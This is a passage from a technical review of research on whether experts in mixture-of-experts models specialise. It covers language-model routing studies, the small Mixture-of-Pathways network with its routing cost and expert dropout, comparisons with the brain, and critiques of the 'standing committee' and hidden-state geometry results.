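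In a further test, the researchers used the descriptions to write new prompts for 30 OLMoE experts. Each prompt had a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should make more likely. In "the elephant in the room", the second "the" should activate an expert that promotes "room". In most cases, the expert ranked among the eight largest contributors to the target in its layer. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so this ranking shows little more than that the router selected the expert. The test confirms that the descriptions predict routing, but it is weaker evidence about what the experts contribute. The researchers did not remove any expert to see whether the model's prediction changed.

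### One job or many?

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested descriptions of this kind more strictly. They used 15 positive and 85 negative passages for each expert, and the scoring model had to match the context as well as the word. Descriptions produced by the method of Herbst and colleagues scored 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. These scores are not directly comparable with those from the original test, because answering "yes" every time would score 0.67 in that test and 0.26 in the new one. Still, on OLMoE the descriptions did slightly worse than a list of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens.

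Lasy and colleagues think the descriptions fail because an expert has many unrelated functions. One expert, for example, responded both to C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many simpler features, to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select each expert. They sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 features would all fall into one cluster if it covered a single domain, and into about 17 if they were a random assortment. The average was 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, so experts were closer to random assortments than to single-domain specialists.

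Combining such different jobs in one expert might make sense. Text about herbs rarely contains C++ directives, so one expert can store both with little interference. Descriptions based on an expert's strongest outputs could easily capture one of its jobs and miss the rest. When Lasy and colleagues built descriptions from 45 separate features per expert, the scores rose to 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b. People can therefore describe how experts differ, but often only by listing several jobs for each expert.

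### What an expert receives and what it promotes

Herbst and colleagues also measured specialisation without written descriptions. They sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into $k$ clusters of related tokens, with $k$ ranging from 10 broad groups to 5,000 narrow ones. One of the narrow clusters contained words about bees and honey. For each expert, they calculated the share $P(c)$ of its tokens in each cluster $c$ and compared it with $Q(c)$, the average share over all experts in the layer. The specialisation score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two:

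$$S = \tfrac12 \sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac12 \sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

A score of 0 means that the expert matches the layer average, and a score of 1 means that the two have no overlap. If two clusters are equally common and an expert handles only one of them, then $P = (1, 0)$, $Q = (0.5, 0.5)$ and the score is about 0.31. A small sample can look specialised by chance, so Herbst and colleagues subtracted the score that an expert would get from the same number of randomly drawn tokens.

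They calculated the score twice for each expert. "Routing specialisation" uses the tokens that the expert receives. "Functional specialisation" uses the tokens that its output makes more likely, which they estimated by applying the model's final step, the conversion of a hidden state into next-token scores, directly to the expert's output. This shortcut is unreliable in early layers, whose outputs are still far from a prediction. Three OLMoE experts show how the two scores can differ:

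| Expert's described role | Receives, $k=10$ | Receives, $k=5000$ | Promotes, $k=10$ | Promotes, $k=5000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Rules of role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Names from Asia and Africa | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The role-playing expert mostly receives common words such as "and" or "into", but it promotes words such as "dungeon" and "damage", so counting its input tokens would not have revealed its speciality. The names expert shows the opposite pattern. The router sends it distinctive fragments of names, and it promotes a wide variety of other fragments.

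Across OLMoE, functional specialisation rose steeply in the late layers and was much higher when the vocabulary was divided into 5,000 clusters than into 10. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the late experts are fine-grained task specialists. A module for a broad domain such as biology should already stand out with only 10 clusters.

Part of that gap comes from the score itself. Splitting a cluster in two can raise a Jensen–Shannon divergence but never lower it, so finer clusters tend to score higher regardless of how the experts behave. Subtracting the random baseline corrects for small samples but not for this effect. The low scores at $k = 10$ are therefore better evidence against broad domain modules than the rise at $k = 5000$ is for specialisation in narrow tasks.

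### Language experts and task experts

Experts can also divide work more broadly, by language. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the same sentences in English and 12 other languages through Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, and compared the routing. In the first and last layers, the models tended to route translations to different experts from the English original. In the middle layers, they routed them to similar ones. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) largely confirms this pattern.

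The sharing was weaker for languages in which a model performed poorly. All four models performed badly in Bambara, a West African language, and their routing for it differed from that for English throughout the network. OLMoE, trained mainly on English, shared middle-layer experts only for a few widely used languages, such as French and Chinese.

Bandarkar and colleagues next looked for individual specialists. They counted an expert as multilingual if the share of tokens that activated it was at least 30 percentage points higher in some non-English language than in general English text. They identified mathematics and medicine experts in the same way, using English texts on those subjects. No multilingual expert in any of the four models was also a mathematics or medicine expert.

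This separation may be less striking than it sounds, because so few experts passed the threshold. In one later experiment, the researchers selected 22 mathematics experts from the 3,584 experts in 28 layers of Qwen3. Two small sets chosen at random from so many could easily share no experts.

The steering experiments provide better evidence. Bandarkar and colleagues used English text to find mathematics experts, then raised the router's scores for those experts, only in the middle layers, while the model solved mathematics problems in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Gains on medical questions were about one point or less. Steering layers slightly outside the middle made performance worse, as did boosting multilingual experts. The gains are small, and the researchers tuned the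 intervention for each model. But experts found with English text also helped with Swahili problems, a kind of reuse that Csordás and colleagues failed to find in their addition networks.

### From one layer to the next

A pathway needs experts in successive layers to work together. *Exploiting Inter-Layer Expert Affinity for Accelerating Mixture-of-Experts Model Inference* (Yao, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) looked for such links in order to run MoE models faster. Large models spread their experts over several GPUs, and moving tokens between GPUs takes time. If most tokens that use expert 3 in one layer go on to expert 7 in the next, putting both experts on the same GPU reduces this movement.

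In models trained with 8 to 64 experts per layer and one active expert per token, most experts were followed by a few experts in the next layer much more often than by the rest. When a 64-expert model was spread over 4 GPUs, placing experts that often followed each other on the same GPU kept more than half the tokens on one GPU from one layer to the next. The expected share would be a quarter if the choice of expert in one layer were unrelated to the choice in the next. With 32 GPUs, the share was 28%, compared with an expected 3%.

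Nothing in the training rewarded these links. They were very strong in the first few hundred steps, but only because the router was sending nearly everything to a few experts. They weakened as the load evened out, then strengthened steadily between steps 2,000 and 18,000. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, attribute the same observation to Cai and colleagues (2024). They add that the links develop slowly and incompletely on their own, so they designed a loss to strengthen them.

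Coupling could also arise without either expert using the other's output. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so routers in neighbouring layers receive similar vectors. If both respond to the word "the", their choices will be correlated. Links between experts in neighbouring layers also don't guarantee a stable route through the whole network. If tokens followed the favoured link half the time, independently at each step, only about one in 2,000 would stay on the favoured route through 12 layers.

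### How far this evidence meets the three criteria

Most of these studies bear on distinctness, showing that different inputs use different experts, although *The Illusion of Specialization* disputes how far this goes. They mostly examine experts one at a time or layer by layer. Yao and colleagues followed tokens between layers, but did not examine whether arithmetic and French take different routes. The expert placement they derived from one text collection worked almost equally well for web pages and customer reviews, so the links they found between experts may have little to do with subject matter.

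None of these researchers trained the same model again from different starting weights and compared the routes, so consistency between training runs remains untested. Muennighoff and colleagues did find that routing was fairly stable within one run. After 1% of OLMoE's training, up to about 60% of its expert choices already matched those of the finished model, compared with 12.5% for random routing. But these early choices could still be an accident of the starting weights. The language pattern that Bandarkar and colleagues found in several models is better evidence that the data shape the routing, though it concerns whole layers rather than particular routes.

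None of these studies tested whether a pathway is self-sufficient by removing every expert outside it. Bandarkar and colleagues came closest by switching off selected experts. They could suppress many multilingual experts in the middle layers, or task experts in the early and late layers, without much harm. Suppressing multilingual experts in the early and late layers, or task experts in the middle layers, caused large losses. This shows where each group matters, but most of the network was still running in every case.

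## Evidence that pathways need added pressures: the Mixture-of-Pathways model

Cook and colleagues ran two experiments that the studies of language models lacked. They trained the same network repeatedly from different starting weights and compared the routes, and they blocked experts with low routing weights to see whether the remaining experts were enough to perform the task. Each network takes about an hour to train on one graphics processor, so they were able to do 180 training runs. They call a network trained with all three of their added pressures (the routing cost, its scaling by task performance and expert dropout) a Mixture-of-Pathways model.

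The question came from neuroscience. Brain regions differ in their cell types and connections, and one region can take part in many pathways, depending on the task. Most earlier models of interacting regions used a fixed circuit, so they could not show how regions come to work together. A router that learns where to send each input allows the circuit to form during training.

### A small network with 82 tasks

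The network has three layers, each with three experts. One expert is a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. The other two are gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that process a sequence one step at a time and carry memory between steps. One GRU has 16 neurons and the other has 32. The router in each layer is also a GRU, with 64 neurons.

The router sets new weights at every time step. There is no top-k step, so all three experts always contribute.

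The tasks come from Mod-Cog, a collection that expands 20 standard laboratory tasks to 82 by adding versions with timed intervals or sequences of responses. In the "go" task, the network receives a stimulus and must report its value once a fixation signal switches off. In a decision task, it must report which value in one channel was strongest on average and ignore a second channel. A delayed version of the decision task also requires memory. Most trials last between 0.8 and 3 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. The correct output is zero while the fixation signal is on and one of 16 values afterward.

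The input also includes a label for the current task, so the router does not have to infer the task, unlike the gates in the experiment by Sandbrink and colleagues. Every training batch mixes the tasks, with about 27 trials of each, whereas Sandbrink and colleagues needed long blocks of a single task.

### Putting a price on a route

To compare routes between training runs, Cook and colleagues gave each one a price that depends on the size of its experts. For task $i$, which lasts $T_i$ time steps, the price is

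$$C_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t}\sum_{j} w_{i,j,t}\, s_j^2,$$

where $w_{i,j,t}$ is the routing weight of expert $j$ at step $t$ and $s_j$ is the number of neurons in that expert. They call this the learned pathway complexity. They square the size because the memory needed to store a recurrent network's weights grows with the square of its number of neurons. Skip connections are free.

Suppose a layer puts a weight of 0.7 on the skip connection, 0.2 on the small expert and 0.1 on the large one. Its complexity is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 256 + 0.1 × 1,024 = 153.6. The large expert accounts for two thirds of the total even though it has the smallest weight. A route's complexity is the sum of the complexities of the three layers.

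The first added pressure, the routing cost, puts this quantity into the loss, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$ of 0.00001. On its own, the cost creates a shortcut. A network can reduce it to zero by sending everything through the skip connections and solving nothing. The second pressure removes most of the temptation by dividing each task's cost by the network's current error on that task. In slightly simplified form, the loss becomes

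$$L = L_{\text{fix}} + \sum_i \left( L_i + \frac{\alpha\, C_i}{L_i + \epsilon} \right).$$

Here $L_{\text{fix}}$ penalises any output during the fixation period, $L_i$ is the error on task $i$ during the response period, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Because of this scaling, using large experts adds little to the loss while the network is learning a task and much more once it has learned it. A network that guesses evenly among 16 values has an error of about 2.77, so a route with a complexity of 153.6 adds 0.0006 to the loss. When the error has fallen to 0.05, the same route adds 0.031, about 55 times as much.

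The formula can penalize confidence in the correct answer, a side effect that Cook and colleagues do not discuss. For a fixed route, and ignoring $\epsilon$, the sum $L_i + \alpha C_i / L_i$ is smallest when $L_i = \sqrt{\alpha C_i}$. At the chosen $\alpha$ and a complexity of 1,000, this minimum is at an error of 0.1, or a probability of about 90% on the correct answer. Past that point, greater certainty raises the total loss unless the route also becomes less complex. This assumes that gradients pass through the denominator. The effect should rarely change which answer the network prefers, but with a coefficient ten times larger the minimum moves to a probability of about 73%.

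### Comparing twenty runs

To test consistency, Cook and colleagues trained 20 networks with each version of the loss and ran every network on 50 trials of each task. This gave each network a list of 82 complexities, one per task. They then calculated the correlation between the lists for every pair of networks. The correlation is close to 1 if both networks use complex routes for the same tasks and simple routes for the rest, and close to 0 if their choices are unrelated.

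| Training | Mean correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.03 |
| Routing cost | 0.15 |
| Routing cost scaled by performance | 0.71 |
| Scaled cost plus expert dropout | 0.51 |

In the baseline, the complexity of a task's route in one network barely predicted its complexity in another. This fits Shi and colleagues' theory of parallel pathways, in which chance differences between starting weights determine which pathway carries a feature. It is also consistent with the neural race reduction. In that theory, routes that many tasks share have an advantage, but this does not imply that a given task should use a large expert or a small one.

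The routing cost alone helped only a little, and most of the improvement came with the scaling. However, Cook and colleagues' printed formulas sum the unscaled cost over time steps but average the scaled cost. For a 20-step task, the unscaled cost would therefore be 20 times as large, before any division by the error. If the code matches the formulas, part of the jump from 0.15 to 0.71 could come from a change in the cost's overall strength.

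Dropout then reduced the correlation to 0.51, so one network's complexities account for about a quarter of the variation in another's (0.51² ≈ 0.26). The finished model is far more consistent than the baseline, but two copies of it still differ on many tasks.

A more basic problem is that consistency is measured using the same quantity that the loss penalises. Training pushes each network towards the route with the lowest penalty that still solves the task. Some tasks need more computation than others, so networks trained this way should arrive at similar penalties for the same task, whether or not they solve it in the same way. This outcome was not guaranteed, since a network could have given all its routes equally low penalties, and networks trained with the unscaled penalty showed little agreement. Still, the result is better evidence that penalties are consistent across networks than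 that routes are.

Two quite different routes can have the same complexity score. Weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 on the skip connection, the small expert and the large expert also give 0.6 × 256 = 153.6. This layer never uses the large expert, while the layer in the earlier example gets two thirds of its complexity from it. The score also doesn't depend on the order of the layers, so a network that uses its large expert only in the first layer gets the same score as one that uses it only in the third.

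The measure can also miss pathways that exist. Without a routing cost, the size of an expert matters only if a task needs the extra neurons. One baseline network might use its large experts for memory tasks and its small ones for simple responses, and another might do the reverse. Both networks would divide the tasks the same way, yet their complexities would be negatively correlated. If some pairs of networks agree and others are reversed, the average correlation could easily be near zero. The figure of 0.03 is therefore good evidence that baseline networks have no stable link between tasks and expert size, but weaker evidence that they have no stable groups of tasks.

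Comparing networks by which tasks they route similarly would address both problems. Each task has nine routing weights, three in each layer. A researcher could measure how similar these weights are for every pair of tasks in one network, then check whether the same pairs are similar in another. The result would not depend on the penalty for using an expert or on which expert took which role.

### Removing experts with low weights

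To test whether the pathways were self-sufficient, Cook and colleagues blocked every expert whose routing weight was below a threshold. In networks trained without dropout, blocking experts with weights under 0.025 cut average accuracy from 98.2% to 16.4%. Random guessing among 16 values would score about 6%.

Experts with so little weight may matter so much because their outputs can be large. Cook and colleagues describe them as contributing 2.5% or less of a layer's output, but this is true only if all the experts produce outputs of similar size. Their GRUs use ReLU, which sets no upper limit on activity. An expert with an output of length 40 and a weight of 0.025 contributes a vector of length 1, as much as an expert with an output of length 2 and a weight of 0.5. Herbst and colleagues avoided this problem in language models by multiplying the routing weight by the length of the output.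 Recurrence probably adds to the damage, because an error at one time step also changes the memory that the next step starts from.

The third pressure, expert dropout, trains the network to do without these small contributions. At each time step of training, expert $j$ switches off with probability

$$p_j = \begin{cases} \beta - \dfrac{\beta}{\gamma}\, w_j & \text{if } w_j < \gamma, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

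Cook and colleagues set the threshold $\gamma$ to 0.1 and the maximum probability $\beta$ to 0.8. An expert with a weight of 0.05 then has a 0.8 − 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 chance of removal. The chance rises towards 0.8 as the weight approaches zero, and an expert with a weight of 0.1 or more is never removed.

They chose a maximum dropout probability of 0.8 after training ten networks at each of 11 values between 0 and 1. At 0.8, blocking experts with weights under 0.025 reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 74.4%. A figure caption in the same paper instead gives 86.5% and 77.7%, and gives 15.1% rather than 16.4% for the networks without dropout, but dropout prevents the collapse in both sets of figures.

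But it also lowers accuracy from about 98% to 86% even with every expert in place, so the network makes roughly eight times as many errors. Cook and colleagues call this a relatively minor impact, which seems an understatement for tasks on which the unmodified network was almost perfect. The change may still be worthwhile for someone who wants to run part of a network alone, since 74% accuracy is much better than 16%.

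It is unclear whether the comparison varies only dropout. Cook and colleagues call the networks without dropout baseline models, but they also describe these networks' routing as replicable, which was true only of networks with a routing cost. If the networks without dropout had no routing cost and those with dropout did, the two groups differ in routing cost as well as dropout.

The test also closely resembles the training. The networks were trained to tolerate the loss of experts with weights under 0.1, and the test removed experts with weights under 0.025. The networks could pass by not relying on low-weight experts for anything important, which is useful robustness but does not require separate pathways for different tasks. The set of removed experts also changes at every time step, because the routing weights do. A harder test would choose the experts for a group of tasks in advance,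 remove all the others for the whole trial, and measure accuracy on those tasks.

### Ten groups of tasks

The remaining criterion is distinctness. Cook and colleagues averaged each task's routing weights over three phases: before the stimulus, during it, and during the response. With three experts in each of three layers, this gives 27 numbers per task. They then sorted the tasks into ten groups using k-means clustering, which aims to keep each item close to its group's average.

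In the Mixture-of-Pathways model, several groups contained more than 20 tasks and many others contained only a few. The baseline groups were more even in size, and their largest group was significantly smaller. Cook and colleagues take the uneven sizes as a sign of distinct pathways, with a few common routes for most tasks and special routes for the rest. They also found that the baseline groups did not differ much from one another in the combinations of experts they used.

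Group sizes measure this only indirectly. K-means returns ten groups even when tasks vary smoothly in how much computation they use. A very large group means that many tasks share a route, which would also happen if the router had partly collapsed. Comparing the distances between groups with the spread within them would be more informative. The differences between groups may also be modest, since the large experts had an average weight of only 0.11 even in the group that relied on them most.

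The network's routing changed within individual trials. In one trial of the go task, the network relied on skip connections during the waiting period. When the response began, it switched to the small experts in the first two layers and kept the skip connection in the third. In a trial of a harder decision task, it changed routes several times. The pathways therefore depend on the stage of a task as well as which task it is, a pattern that averaging over whole tasks would hide.

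But an expert with a low routing weight may still be active. Cook and colleagues report that most tasks use only skip connections until the response phase, because the correct output until then is zero. In a delayed task, the network has to store a stimulus during that time, and a skip connection has no memory. One of the GRUs must therefore store it, either an expert that keeps running with a weight close to zero or a router. In either case, the storage adds almost nothing to the complexity measure.

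The routers may do part of the work that appears to happen along low-complexity routes, although each router outputs only three weights at each step, which limits what it can pass on. A router is a GRU with 64 neurons, which would have a complexity of 4,096 by the paper's formula, four times that of the largest expert, but the routing cost doesn't include the routers. Cook and colleagues also used separate GRUs of this size to measure how hard each task was, and these could learn the tasks to 99% accuracy without any experts.

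### Comparisons with the brain

Cook and colleagues next asked whether their model uses large experts the way the brain uses its more complex regions. They first compared it with the multiple-demand system, a network of frontal and parietal areas that becomes active during difficult tasks of almost any kind. They measured a task's difficulty by the median number of training steps that a separate GRU needed to learn it, over five attempts. The Mixture-of-Pathways model used more complex routes for harder tasks, while the baseline showed no such relationship.

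An earlier short paper, *Brain-Like Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (Cook, Akarca and colleagues, 2025), reported a similar contrast for networks without dropout. Over five training runs, the correlation between difficulty and complexity was 0.12 in the baseline and 0.62 with the scaled cost.

A second comparison used ablation. People with damage to the multiple-demand system struggle with difficult tasks but can usually still do simple ones. When Cook and colleagues disabled the large expert in every layer, the Mixture-of-Pathways model still performed the simplest tasks accurately, but its accuracy on difficult tasks fell sharply. The baseline model's accuracy fell to near chance on all tasks.

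This result follows fairly directly from the routing cost, which had already moved easy tasks away from the large experts. It is also only half of a double dissociation, since Cook and colleagues do not report an ablation that harmed easy tasks and spared difficult ones. Such an ablation may not be possible in this design if difficult tasks also depend on the small experts. The large experts would then be extra capacity for hard problems, which reasonably describes the multiple-demand system but differs from having separate routes for arithmetic and French.

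The third comparison concerns learning. Animals can learn simple skills with subcortical regions, which lie beneath the cortex, but need the cortex to learn complex ones. After enough practice, simpler regions can often take over the complex skills. In the Mixture-of-Pathways model, difficult tasks first moved to more complex routes and then gradually to simpler ones. Harder tasks tended to have larger increases in route complexity during the first tenth of training, with a correlation of 0.31. In the baseline, the correlation was −0.48.

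The scaled penalty should produce the later move to routes with smaller experts, since it penalizes large experts more as the error falls. The early rise in complexity follows less obviously from the formula, which removes most of the penalty on hard tasks but does not reward a network for using large experts. However, task difficulty correlates only weakly with how much complexity rises, accounting for about a tenth of the variation.

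The opposite trend in the baseline has no good explanation. Cook and colleagues attribute it to training that minimises the routing loss and so moves unsolved tasks onto simple routes too early, but their formulas give the baseline no routing loss.

An unsigned online summary of the version that Cook and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has a table of results for several variants of the model. The table's last column gives the correlation between a task's difficulty and the early rise in its complexity.

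| Model | Accuracy | Difficulty and complexity | Difficulty and early rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.1% | −0.01 | −0.49 |
| Mixture-of-Pathways | 83.0% | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Without dropout | 90.1% | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Cost ten times weaker | 89.7% | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Cost ten times stronger | 69.0% | −0.57 | −0.37 |

These accuracies are lower than those in the dropout experiment, especially for the baseline, and the reason is unclear. They still help separate the effects of the three pressures. The scaled cost without dropout lowers accuracy by only one point, so dropout causes most of the decline. Removing dropout barely changes the link between difficulty and complexity, but it nearly eliminates the early rise. This seems to conflict with the short paper, in which Cook and colleagues described the same early rise in networks without dropout, though they judged it from plotted learning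 curves and gave no correlation.

The strength of the routing penalty matters even more. With a coefficient ten times larger, the relationship reverses, and harder tasks use simpler routes. The network has probably stopped solving many hard tasks and sends them through the skip connections, a shortcut that the scaling was meant to prevent. With a coefficient ten times smaller, the link between difficulty and complexity is slightly stronger than in the chosen model, and accuracy is higher. A routing penalty can produce brain-like routing or its opposite, depending on a coefficient that the researchers set by hand. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that future work may find a better way to choose it.

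### Whether larger networks need the same pressures

Cook and colleagues write that inductive biases are required for pathways to form. Their experiments provide good evidence that the three biases together change this network's routing in the intended direction, but weaker evidence that a network needs these three in particular. They added the biases one after another, so they do not show how consistent the routes would be with dropout alone, or whether some other pressure would work as well. In the published abstract, they say more cautiously that the biases "encourage pathway formation", though they still hold that heterogeneous regions do not form pathways by themselves.

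The baseline also lacks top-k routing, which is standard in language models and prevents a network from depending on dozens of tiny contributions. Top-k routing alone may therefore achieve part of what expert dropout does in the small model. But it would not make a language model's pathways self-sufficient, because the next token can use different experts, and a whole document may need most of them.

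The routing cost has no direct equivalent in these models either, because their experts are usually all the same size and would therefore incur the same penalty. Cook and colleagues suggest that their cost could serve as a task-driven form of load balancing. However, it does nearly the opposite of the usual load-balancing loss, because it favours smaller experts and allows heavy use of a large one only where a task seems to need it.

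The small model also differs from language models in scale. It has nine experts, three of which compute nothing, and 82 short tasks with explicit labels. A language model can have thousands of experts, and its text has no task labels and does not divide neatly into tasks. Each layer of the small model has only two working experts for all 82 tasks, so routes can differ mainly in how much computation they use. With 64 or 128 experts in a layer, routes can handle different content using the same amount of computation. The finding that pathways do not appear by default in the small model is therefore compatible with the finding that experts in OLMoE handle different kinds of text. Cook and colleagues note that testing whether their method scales would require larger models and harder tasks.

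In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) applied a different pressure to a full-sized architecture. They divided the layers of an already trained language model into four expert modules, matched to well-studied human brain networks for functions such as language, logic and social reasoning. They then continued training with a curriculum, a planned sequence of training material, that induced each module to specialise. They chose this division in advance, whereas Cook and colleagues specified only the penalty for using each expert and let training determine which tasks used it.

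## Arguments that expert specialisation is mostly apparent

Cook and colleagues found that small networks did not form stable pathways without added pressures, but several studies found experts with recognisable functions in ordinary language models. Much of that specialisation may be only apparent, and three papers from 2026 argue something close to this. According to *The Illusion of Specialization*, a few experts do most of the processing, whatever the subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that routing follows the arrangement of a model's hidden states, in patterns that people often can't interpret. Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert has many unrelated functions.

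### The standing committee

*The Illusion of Specialization* compares routing across subjects in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It uses questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which the researchers sorted into nine domains such as mathematics, chemistry, and business and law.

For each question, they recorded the router's softmax output $p_i(x)$ for every expert at the last token. The average over all questions in domain $\tau$ is the expert's contribution index:

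$$c_{i,\tau} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \tau}\,[\,p_i(x)\,].$$

An expert with an index of 0.1 in chemistry gets a tenth of the router's weight, on average, at the end of a chemistry question.

The researchers then ranked the experts in each layer by this index, separately for each domain. An expert became a candidate if it ranked in the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains, or at least eight of the nine. The "standing committee" consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both average rank and stability of rank. Suppose candidate A has an average rank of 1.5 with a variance of 2, B has 3 with a variance of 0.5, and C has 4 with a variance of 1. A and B are in the committee, but C is not, because B has a better average rank and its rank varies less.

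The committees had between one and five members. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. The researchers compared domains using the Jaccard similarity of their top-$k$ sets, which is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged about 0.87 in all three models. With sets of eight experts, two domains typically share seven or eight. Two random sets of eight from OLMoE's 64 experts would share only one on average.

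Committee members tended to handle words such as "which", "suppose" and "the", while chemical symbols and financial terms went to many different experts. The researchers conclude that the committee handles grammar and reasoning, and peripheral experts supply knowledge of particular subjects. They therefore accept that some experts specialise, but think this is much less common than people believe.

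### How much of the committee comes from the method

In the layer-by-layer results, the committee receives more than half of the routing weight in only 15 of 90 layers, and in none of OLMoE's 16, although the abstract describes it as consistently receiving most of the weight.

The researchers also report a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all experts receive equal weight and close to 1 if one expert receives nearly everything. It averages 0.90 for OLMoE, 0.92 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.95 for Qwen3. If the same $k$ of $N$ experts always shared the weight equally, the coefficient would be $1 - k/N$, or 0.88, 0.91 and 0.94. The coefficients therefore add little to the finding that the same experts recur. The formula also gives almost the same increase for Qwen3, whose higher figure the researchers take as a sign that larger pools of experts strengthen the dominant group.

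The selection rule also keeps committees small, because at most nine experts can rank in the top eight in at least eight of nine domains, however many experts a layer has. Membership also changes considerably with $k$. In OLMoE, only 39% of the committee members remained when $k$ was lowered from 8 to 6, and fewer than 30% remained when it was raised to 12 or 16.

The overlap of 0.87 is harder to dismiss, but it describes only the last token of each question. At that point the model has to choose an answer, whatever the subject. If every prompt ends with "Answer:", as is common with this exam, even the token is the same. The overlap should therefore be high if experts specialise in narrow operations, as Herbst and colleagues believe.

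The experts that process one token are also a poor guide to those that process the whole text. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) reports that neighbouring tokens shared only 35% of their experts on average across eight models, and that tokens three positions apart shared 26%.

A model can also use different experts to read a prompt than to answer it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that the later layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The experts differed more once the model began to answer the question. They suspect that this happens because gpt-oss begins all its answers in much the same way, so its late hidden states become similar before it starts to write. They did not see a comparable effect in a version of ERNIE-4.5 that does not write out its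 reasoning first.

The nine domains in the committee study also share a multiple-choice format, and format affects which neurons inside the experts contribute most. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output and compared the top-scoring neurons for different kinds of text. Two samples with the same content and format shared 67% of their top-scoring neurons for multiple-choice questions and 61% for longer written answers. When the content category stayed the same but the format changed, the share fell to 35%.

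The committee researchers repeated their analysis with DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 samples of web text in ten languages. They again found small committees and concluded that the exam format was not the cause. But most of the members were different. In the 14 layers for which they give results, only eight of the 32 committee members found with exam questions were also on the web-text committees. Random committees of the same sizes would share about one member, so a few experts seem to be prominent in both kinds of text, while most of the others depend on what the model is reading.

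A group of experts that dominated every token would also be hard to reconcile with load-balancing losses. But sending the last token of every exam question to the same eight experts would hardly affect such a loss, because these tokens are a tiny share of the training text.

Even at the last token, the routing contains information about the subject. Before looking for committees, the researchers kept only domains with distinctive routing, meaning that the routing vectors for a domain's questions were closer to one another than to those of the nearest other domain. All nine domains evidently passed, since the results count agreement out of nine. The leading experts can therefore be the same in every subject while the routing weights still differ.

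The researchers also blocked the committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. In three representative layers, this cut accuracy from 39% to 12%, 9% and 3%. They did not block other experts for comparison. The model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was worse than random guessing among four options. This suggests general damage more than the loss of a reasoning skill.

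### Routing and the geometry of hidden states

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the fact that a router is a linear map. If $P$ is its weight matrix, the scores of two tokens with hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ differ by $P(h_i - h_j)$, so tokens with nearly the same hidden state receive nearly the same scores.

Their first proposition makes this more precise by using the fact that a model's hidden states lie mostly along a limited number of directions. Let $\Pi_r$ be the operation that keeps the $r$ most important directions and discards the rest. Then

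$$\lVert Ph_i - Ph_j \rVert \;\le\; \lVert P\Pi_r \rVert \, \lVert \Pi_r (h_i - h_j) \rVert \;+\; \lVert P(I - \Pi_r)(h_i - h_j) \rVert .$$

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' scores. On the right, the first term multiplies the router's sensitivity to the main directions by the distance between the tokens along those directions. The last term covers everything in the discarded directions and is usually small, so two tokens that are close along the main directions must have close scores.

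Hidden states can receive similar router scores without being similar themselves. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the router uses only the first. The states (1, 0) and (1, 5) are far apart but receive the same scores. The abstract describes similar hidden states as both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but the proposition supports only the claim that they are sufficient.

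Even when hidden states are similar, top-k selection can choose different experts, because a small change in scores can swap the last expert selected for the next in line. When researchers kept only the 1,200 most important of 2,048 directions in one test, the highest-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-place expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Directions that contribute little to the distance between hidden states can therefore still affect which experts run.

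To check the proposition, they compared every pair of tokens from 16 passages of web text at the middle layer of five MoE models. Tokens with similar hidden states always had similar scores, but tokens with different hidden states sometimes did too. The same relationship held between whole passages, 100 from the web and 100 about mathematics. Passages from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states and to use different experts, which explains why earlier studies had found differences between domains.

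Context also changes a token's hidden state, which changes its routing. In its first layer, gpt-oss-20b routed the word "apple" to largely the same experts whether it appeared in an everyday sentence or in computer code, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

### The 60% overlap

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then asked whether people can interpret these patterns. They collected solutions that 60 language models wrote to 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Experts in different models can't be matched, so they had each of three MoE models process all the solutions and compared expert use within each model. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of expert use, then measured the Jaccard similarity between these sets.

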